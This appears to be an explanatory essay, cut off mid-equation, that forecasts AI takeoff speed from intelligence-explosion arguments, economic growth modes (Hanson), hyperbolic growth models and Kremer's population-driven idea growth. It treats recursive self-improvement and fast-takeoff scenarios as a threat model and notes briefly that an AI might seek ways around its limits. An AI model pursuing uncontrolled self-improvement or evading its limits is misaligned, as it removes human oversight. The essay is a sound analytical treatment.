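# Forecasting AI takeoff speed from human evolution, economic growth and past tools of thought

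## What takeoff speed means and what an argument from history must show

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. Takeoff speed is how long that takes. The question arises because AI might do AI research. If AI systems come to do most of it, progress that would have taken human researchers alone ten years might take one year, or a week. It could still take ten years if something other than a shortage of researchers limits the field.

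The middle answer is already drastic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats even a tenfold speed-up as dangerous. At that rate, each year brings as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. Takeoff speed also affects how to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever has the first such AI in a very fast takeoff controls the process, so the technical details have to be right beforehand, while a slower takeoff gives more reason to build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

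### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

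"Unquestionably" is too strong. The premises imply that the machine can design something better than itself, but not that the improvement is large or that the successor can improve on itself by as much again. If each machine adds half of what its predecessor added, the total gain never exceeds twice the first step. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that they can design. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about whether anything like this holds, and for how many rounds.

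Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Forethought uses the term very broadly, whether humans still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the loop dies out or accelerates explosively. By that definition, the loop is already running in a small way, since AI has found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and helped to write the code of new AI systems. We can therefore infer little about takeoff speed from the loop's existence. "Intelligence explosion" is the stronger idea that the loop would carry machines far past human intelligence. Some economists reserve the phrase for the even stronger idea of growth to infinity in finite time.

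### Fast or slow, continuous or abrupt

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It is hard to say when a takeoff starts and ends. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines the start as the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the end as the point when AI could automate all of them.

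In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test for a slow takeoff that requires no judgement about intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four-year period must end first because any year in which a growing economy doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles, so if the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow. Christiano thought a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm was more likely than a breakthrough inside a small group, because people generally work out how to make a slightly worse version of a thing before they work out how to make the thing, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the world.

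"Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas output growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. The arithmetic in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning even a slow takeoff could give. If AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output also triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 percent of human output. The total therefore grew from about 1 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. The takeoff counts as slow, even though AI barely showed in the output figures five years before the one-year doubling ended. If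 AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling would have come before it, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one comparison to estimates of past world output, checking whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though records from then are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, so it was slow by Christiano's standard.

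One weakness of the test is that output lags behind AI capability. An AI system could far exceed human ability for some time before enough firms had adopted it to affect measured world output.

Speed is also different from continuity, though the two are often confused. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) measures abruptness by the number of years of past progress that an advance covers at once. If a machine's score has risen by one point a year and a new design adds thirty, that is a thirty-year discontinuity. A takeoff could pass through every intermediate level within a year, or it could begin with a single jump followed by decades of unremarkable improvement. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but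 fast" for growth that follows one accelerating trend. It notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits such a trend, even though the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Continuity also does not guarantee a warning. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that progress can look gradual afterwards, to someone who knows which measure to graph, without having looked gradual at the time.

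### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most arguments about takeoff speed depend on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and takes ten years to reach 2, it takes another ten years to reach 4 under exponential growth, but only five under hyperbolic growth in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

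| Size reached | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 18.75 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | about a week before year 20 |

The hyperbolic curve's doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on. These times add up to 20 years, so in theory the curve doubles infinitely many times by year 20. For the first ten years, though, it stays below the exponential curve (1.33 against 1.41 at year five), so early data may give little hint of the later acceleration.

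One equation covers both shapes:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the growing quantity, dx/dt is how fast it increases, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, a·x^b. When b is 0, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. When b is above 0, the rate rises with x, and each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. The table's hyperbolic column uses b = 1. With b = 0.1, each doubling is only about 7 percent shorter, but the curve still reaches infinity, around year 149. When b is below 0, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

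The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, shows how much the speed of a takeoff depends on the assumed growth curve. If intelligence grew exponentially at 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's, it doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

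Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. The equation describes only part of the path, and some limit takes over before the final date. Forethought argues that one especially likely limit is the time each trip round the loop takes. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff sketched the case without such a limit. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles every two years, and that programs running on those computers take over the research behind the doubling. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and speed becomes infinite at year 4. But a new way of making chips can take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. Once trips round the loop can get no shorter, only a finite number fit in before any given date, so their finite gains can't add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a fixed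 date, or it can settle into a new exponential much steeper than the old one.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958. The best value of b was about 1, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to that date, population was ahead of the forecast. But Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that proponents of an intelligence explosion have to show that fast growth will last through several further orders of magnitude.

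### The reinvestment factor

The equation describes the curve but not the mechanism that produces it. To describe the mechanism, Yudkowsky (2013) borrows a number, k, from nuclear physics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

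On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn in stages out of a pile of uranium and graphite. At each stage the neutron level rose and then flattened, until the last pull raised k, the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next round, to 1.0006. The level then doubled about every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000 times. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Speed therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

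For AI, k is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces when someone, or the AI itself, reinvests it in improving the AI. Yudkowsky describes three regimes. If k is below 1, perhaps because each further step in ability needs exponentially more computing power, the result is a "fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", which resembles the steady compounding of the modern world economy. If k is well above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short, the result is an explosion.

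He offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence, and writes in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended", since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also points out that an AI might look for a way around whatever was limiting it, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push the rod back out. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody understands how AI improves well enough to calculate its k in advance.

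### Source, target, cause and quantity

Arguments from history try to fill that gap. Such an argument reasons from a known case, the source, to an unknown case, the target. The same cause must operate in both, because otherwise a resemblance between them could be an accident. The argument also applies a quantity from the source to the target, such as a doubling time, the ratio of one doubling time to the next, or the exponent b.

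The population forecast had all of these. Its source was nearly two thousand years of population estimates, its target was the decades after 1958, and the quantity was b. The cause was that people who can communicate and cooperate become more productive as their numbers grow, and so support a still larger population. The curve fitted the past well, but the forecast failed because people began to have fewer children, which the fit could not have revealed.

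The quantity being measured can also be misleading if its scale is arbitrary. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Unlike world output, intelligence has no agreed unit, so anyone who applies a growth rate from brains or economies to AI has to specify what is growing.

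Forecasters of takeoff have drawn mainly on three sources. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky drew rival comparisons from two of them, economic growth and human evolution, in a debate that began in late 2008. Hanson expects another jump in growth like those in the world economy's past, after which output would double in between a month and a year. Other economists see the same record as one long acceleration, as more people had more ideas. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution, in which later gains in mental ability did not require exponentially more natural selection than earlier ones. The third source is inventions that already help people think, such as writing, printing and the computer, though Yudkowsky objects that people could not use the gains from past discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

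## The view that AI will follow past jumps in economic growth

Robin Hanson bases his forecast on the growth of the whole world economy. He argues that over the past two million years, output has usually grown at a steady rate but has twice switched to a much faster one, first with farming and then with industry. If a third switch resembles the first two, the world economy will go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every few weeks. Hanson thinks the most likely cause of such a switch is machines that can do human work.

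### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson calls each era of steady growth a growth mode. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a series of these modes to 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BC and AD 2000. According to David Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over so long a span. In later work for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to the record of world output.

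Nobody measured world output until a century or two ago, so for earlier dates Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred output from population. When most people live near subsistence, income per head hardly changes, so output rises roughly in line with population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million by around 750,000 BC. The recent figures also involve judgement. In his preferred series, DeLong (1998) multiplied output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods. He chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily", and it adds two doublings to the industrial era.

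Hanson's simplest model gives each mode its own exponential curve and adds the curves together:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Here W is world output at time t, each D is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of a curve at a chosen starting date. The slowest curve makes up nearly all of the total at first, until a faster one that began much smaller overtakes it. Four curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent.

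The 58-year curve matches no obvious era. Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes every switch sharp, whereas the Industrial Revolution was gradual. He therefore tried another way of combining an old economy, x, with a new one, y:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution form and use it to describe how easily one thing replaces another. When a is 1, it is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value close to 0 spreads it over a very long time. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry, a is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology improved farms. Hanson prefers this version, which needs only three curves and has an average error of 1.7 percent. The figures below come from it.

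| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | about 16, of brain size |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The row for animal brains comes from fossils. Since animals became common about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain size to body size raised to the power 2/3 has doubled roughly every 50 million years. Together, these rates imply that the size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years (1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34). Hanson includes brains because an economy of humanlike creatures could not begin until some animal had a human-sized brain, though he grants that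 brain size is not economic output.

Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy didn't grow at the faster rate from the start is that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but they nearly always slow down as the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them transforms the rest, and total growth then rises to match its rate. If new modes start this way, the next one may already exist on a small scale. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Output now doubles about as fast as the journals did then, which suggests to Hanson, "though only weakly", that organised science was behind the industrial mode.

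### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as a past one. The industrial doubling time in his preferred fit is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the speed-up from foraging to farming gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks. The speed-up from brains to foraging gives about 2.1 weeks, and the speed-up from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks.

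Eight years later, Hanson gave a wider range in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In round numbers, he wrote, output doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. He wrote that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives a range of about three weeks to three months.

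| Doubling time before the jump | After a 60-fold speed-up | After a 250-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 6.3 years | 5.5 weeks | 1.3 weeks |

Hanson didn't show his working, but the second row is close to what he published. He seems to have measured the industrial speed-up with the 15-year figure and then applied it to the 6.3-year figure. Either figure can be defended, but mixing them counts part of the Industrial Revolution twice, because the 60-fold jump ends at a doubling time of 15 years and the next jump starts from 6.3 years.

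The two doubling times, 15 years and 6.3 years, differ because the first describes the economy of around 2000 and the second is the rate Hanson's preferred model predicts it will eventually reach. In that model, the industrial curve overtakes the older economy only in 2020, so the world is still in the middle of a long transition. The fitted formula gives a doubling time of about 19 years in 1950 and 14 years in 2000, and it doesn't fall to 7 years until about 2230. A 6.3-year doubling time means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson described growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady, with little sign of a recent acceleration, which fits a finished switch to a 15-year doubling time better than an unfinished switch to a 6.3-year one. On his own premises, then, the safer forecast is a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. Even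 at three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year.

### When it would come and how much warning it would give

Hanson dates the next jump by counting doublings. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he counted nine for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so by this measure the next transition already seemed overdue. If the industrial mode lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next transition should come by around 2075. That date assumes that growth keeps speeding up, since six more doublings at a steady 15 years each would take until about 2098. The original paper gives sample dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on how one counts. Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and concluded that they estimated timing less reliably than growth rates.

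Calling a jump "overdue" also assumes that growth modes end after a set number of doublings. If every doubling instead carries the same chance of a jump, two jumps in about 26 doublings put that chance at about one in thirteen. At 15 years per doubling, the chance of a jump within a century is then about 40 percent, and ten doublings without a jump don't raise it. Two completed modes are too few to show which assumption is right.

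The forecast of little warning follows from how exponential curves add up. A sector that doubles every few weeks can be too small to affect total output and then, a few years later, be larger than the rest of the economy. In Hanson's worked example, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 percent, for example from 5 percent to 5.3 percent, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. The year before, the effect was less than a fifteenth as large. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. In the later article's version of the same path, the economy begins to double annually within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and within two more years it might grow a millionfold.

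This example assumes a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, and it would still count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Under Hanson's formula, starting from today's 15-year doubling time, output grows by a factor of only about 1.5 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and a slow takeoff would need it to double. A switch as sharp as the one from foraging to farming would give even less warning. That switch is the more natural comparison if AI replaces workers, since Hanson attributes its greater sharpness to farming replacing hunting.

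The new mode would also be short. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson notes that it would be over in around a year if it lasted for about as many doublings as earlier modes did and each doubling took a month. What would follow is much less clear. If every mode lasted eight doublings and each grew a hundred times faster than the last, a mode with a two-week doubling time would last 16 weeks, its successor about a day and the one after that about 16 minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into about four months. Hanson doesn't expect this, because he thinks growth would run into fundamental physical limits, probably within a few decades even if the next mode doubled only every two years.

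*Singularity, part 2*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, treats this runaway series as a reason to doubt that the speed-ups stay constant. The last two speed-ups were 250 and 60, a drop by a factor of about four. If the next one shrinks by the same factor, it will be 15, and a 15-year doubling time will become one year. The essay adds that computers and the internet have improved with doubling times of about a year, and so might foreshadow the next growth mode as scientific papers foreshadowed industry. It expects the shift to take around a decade. The essay calls its reasoning a "shot in the dark", which is fair, because any two decreasing numbers fit a shrinking series. But the same two numbers are also the main support for the forecast of a few weeks.

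### Why machine labour could cause a jump

The growth record does not show what would cause the next jump, so Hanson asked which single change could affect nearly the whole economy. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of output, so even a huge advance in one of them would have a limited effect. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than 10 percent of the US economy. Human labour has a much larger share, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages and some of the rest pays for labour indirectly.

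In 2008 Hanson thought whole brain emulation was the most likely way to get machines to do this work within a century. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to identify each part of every neuron, model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the combined model on a computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the program would behave like the original brain. The first copy might cost millions of dollars, and the millionth might cost thousands or less.

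Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. Companies could make a worker far faster than parents and schools can raise one, which alone might double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a worker would also fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. And a larger economy would spend more on improving computers, which would make workers cheaper still. Unlike Good's takeoff, Hanson's doesn't require machines to become more intelligent. The economy could double every month even if no machine ever surpassed the person whose brain it copied.

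How suddenly growth speeds up depends on whether machines become competitive at many jobs at once. Hanson pictures human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. For centuries the sea has covered the shore a little at a time, and this has usually raised wages, because machines that do one task well make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at nearly everything, so once they became cheap enough, the sea would flood a wide plateau. AI systems that master some tasks many years before others would flood a slope instead. Growth could still end up just as fast, but it would rise more gradually and people would have more warning.

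In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson makes the argument without emulations. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks or months, he claims, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. Economists often describe output with the formula

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour, and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one-third, doubling the capital while labour stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. If factories can also make substitutes for almost all workers, labour becomes another kind of capital. The formula then reduces to Y = A·K, which economists call the AK model. In this model, doubling capital doubles output every time, so the economy can grow as fast as its factories can reproduce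 themselves. Hanson considers a doubling time of about a month plausible.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, objects that the AK model stands on a "knife edge" because steady exponential growth requires α to be exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, perhaps because land or raw materials are scarce, returns eventually diminish. If it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. The objection is correct about the long run, but Hanson's argument needs only about ten doublings. If α is 0.9 and wear and tear is ignored, a one-month doubling time lengthens to two months by the time capital has grown a thousandfold. If α is 0.5, it lengthens to 32 months. Small departures from 1 therefore leave most of the jump intact. The harder question is whether factories could reproduce everything that production needs, including mines and power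 stations, or whether one input that is slow to expand would keep α far below 1.

Hanson had earlier been more cautious about rapid change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) treated explosive growth as a question of investment. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for spending now rather than later limits investment, while in a fast mode only the world's total wealth limits it. A mailing-list post headed *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* quotes Hanson's conclusion, in an essay on fast growth, that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broad technologies such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to bring very high growth quickly. The post's writer asked how this fitted with Hanson's later forecast. Hanson could best answer that emulations, unlike computers, don't need people to work with them, so the shortage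 of people that slowed the spread of computers would not slow the spread of emulations. That is a reason to expect faster adoption, but past growth rates don't show that it would happen within five years.

### How much two or three jumps can show

World output has made only two jumps between modes, which is too few to establish much about the next one, even if all of Hanson's other assumptions hold. Suppose the size of every jump is drawn at random from the same distribution. The next jump is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. It therefore has a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range set by the first two, including a one-in-three chance of being smaller than both. Adding the jump from brains to foraging only reduces the chance of falling outside the range to one in two. "A week to a month" is therefore a set of examples rather than a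 range that probably contains the answer.

The three speed-ups in Hanson's preferred fit are similar in size, at about 145, 150 and 250 times, which makes the pattern look more regular than two or three cases normally could. But each number has a weakness. The jump from brains to foraging compares the size of an organ with the size of an economy. The jump from foraging to farming depends on a few estimates of prehistoric population. For example, if steady growth among foragers began 200,000 years ago rather than two million, fitting the same number of doublings into the shorter period would reduce that jump to about 25-fold. The jump from farming to industry ends at a growth rate that the economy has not reached.

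The choice of formula matters even more. In the four-curve sum, the doubling time shrinks by factors of about 150, 270, 15 and 4. Dividing the 15-year industrial doubling time by these factors gives the next mode a doubling time of about five weeks, three weeks, one year or four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email from June 1998, Hanson put the next doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he had adopted the other formula, which shortened his forecast to about two weeks.

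The data don't clearly favour Hanson's preferred formula, which gives the faster forecast, over the four-curve sum. The two have the same number of adjustable values, and the preferred formula's total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller. But when Hanson fitted both to data from before 1900, the sum predicted twentieth-century growth much better. Output grew 37-fold, and the sum predicted 35-fold while the preferred formula predicted 22-fold. The preferred formula did estimate nearly the same industrial doubling time from the pre-1900 data (6.4 years) as from the full data (6.3 years). The choice of formula matters because the sum allows a four-year doubling time, which would be a far milder takeoff.

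Both formulas also assume that history consists of separate modes. Hanson reports that a single hyperbolic curve fits much worse, with an average error of 10 percent, and reaches infinity in 2004. But each of his formulas has eight adjustable values, compared with only two or three for such a curve, and more adjustable values nearly always produce a closer fit.

Hanson replies to such doubts that a weak guide is better than none. In the IEEE Spectrum article he grants that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but thinks it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". He also points out that a forecast of farming or industry based on earlier growth would have seemed as fantastic at the time as his does now. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky similarly sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern, but finds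 Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

These replies support taking another jump seriously more than they support any particular speed. Hanson's wording has often been cautious. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The magazine article opens with an unqualified expectation that a more dramatic change than farming or industry is coming, but Hanson later called that opening a bit too bold and said his last draft had used only "may".

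The pattern also doesn't imply that the next mode will come from AI, as Hanson accepts. In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a reply to Yudkowsky during their 2008 debate, he described his growth estimate as "unconditional", meaning that it covers whatever innovation comes next. He added that, as far as he knew, neither of them claimed that full artificial general intelligence would be that innovation. He also doubts that an intelligence explosion must be the next cause. A modern economy contains millions of possible feedback loops. For example, denser cities produce more innovation, some of which makes it possible to build denser cities. But history contains perhaps five great jumps in growth, even counting the modes before humans, so nearly all such loops have had no comparable effect.

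There is still a reasonable case that AI will cause the next jump. The better reason to think so is Hanson's argument about labour, which starts from what limits growth today and does not depend on the dates or sizes of earlier jumps. If machines could replace nearly all workers and factories could make those machines in a few weeks, the economy could grow explosively even if the farming and industrial revolutions had never happened. If some scarce input prevented that, those two jumps would be little reason to expect a third from AI. A weaker reason is that a new mode of growth may begin as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and computing and AI fit that description better than anything else now visible. But most sectors that grow unusually fast later slow down without changing the whole economy, and an observer looking for the fastest-growing sector in 1400 would have found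 little sign of industry.

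## The view that growth speeds up when ideas produce more researchers

Hanson's growth modes divide economic history into separate eras. Other economists see one long acceleration with the same cause throughout. More people have more ideas, and better ideas let the world support more people. On this reading, growth stopped accelerating around 1900 because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI could restart the acceleration if it let the economy manufacture researchers.

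### Why a larger population would grow faster

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a model with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income rises above a certain level, and because land is limited, crowding then brings income back down to that level. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer people. The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of these inventions, because one person's use of an idea, such as a better way of ploughing, doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Economists call this property nonrivalry.

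With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A·P^(1−λ)

where A is the level of technology, P is population and λ measures how strongly crowding reduces output per head. Dividing by P gives income per head, A·P^(−λ). If income per head stays at a fixed level y, then

P = (A/y)^(1/λ)

When λ is one-third, technology that is 10 percent better supports 33 percent more people, because 1.1 cubed is 1.33. For small changes, population grows 1/λ times as fast as technology. The second assumption makes technology grow at the rate g·P, where g is the inventiveness of each person. Together they give

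growth rate of population = (g/λ)·P

A population that is twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent b of 1. Von Foerster's team had found the same value by fitting a curve without an economic model.

The acceleration doesn't depend on these exact assumptions. If existing technology doesn't help inventors, each of them adds a fixed amount to it instead of a fixed percentage. With λ at one-third, b then falls to two-thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. Kremer also considered whether technology might accelerate by itself, regardless of population size. To match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing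 like that happened.

### Kremer's evidence

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In the best-fitting straight line, the annual population growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

| Period starting | Population | Estimated growth per year | Growth implied by the line |
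|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits population growth well from 1500 to 1900, but much less well in the distant past. In the first row, population grew about 13 times as fast as the line implies, but the error is only 0.03 percentage points, so it hardly affects the overall fit. The 92 percent therefore mostly reflects how well the line fits recent centuries.

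A second test avoids this problem by comparing regions instead of dates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, those with more land had more people and so, according to the model, more inventors. The model therefore predicts that larger regions would have more advanced technology by the time Europeans arrived around 1500.

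Kremer found that regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas with their cities, farms and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the four regions that still had people would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

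Kremer also used the model to calculate how densely populated each region should have been, after choosing a value of g/λ that gave the right answer for the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² predicted for 1500 | People per km² estimated for 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (set to match) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
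| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The model correctly predicts that density hardly rose in Australia and Tasmania, but it puts density in the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate. Another problem is that this value of g/λ is about six times the value from the world population data. With the lower value, the Old World would have grown from 2.6 million people in 10,000 BC to only about 3 million by 1500, compared with an estimated 407 million. No single value fits both tests, at least in the simple version of the model with b equal to 1.

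The ranking of the regions is still the best evidence that population size mattered. But larger landmasses also have more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if extra inventors made no difference.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer expected the acceleration to end. Population can't grow faster than people can have and raise children, but the model sets no such limit on technology. Once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up with it and income per head rises. For example, if λ is one-third and technology improves by 1 percent a year, the land could support 3 percent more people every year. If population grows by only 2 percent, income per head rises by about a third of a percent a year. Beyond a certain income, people choose to have fewer children, so population growth slows while income rises even faster.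 World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the most detailed account of what this view implies for AI. Davidson dates the end of the feedback loop in rich countries to about 1880. Until then, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Afterwards, more output led to richer people instead of more people. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year.

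A steady rate needs explaining too. In the models that Davidson finds most convincing, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but the number of researchers has grown fast enough to make up for it. The economist Charles Jones writes this as

dA/dt = g·P·A^φ

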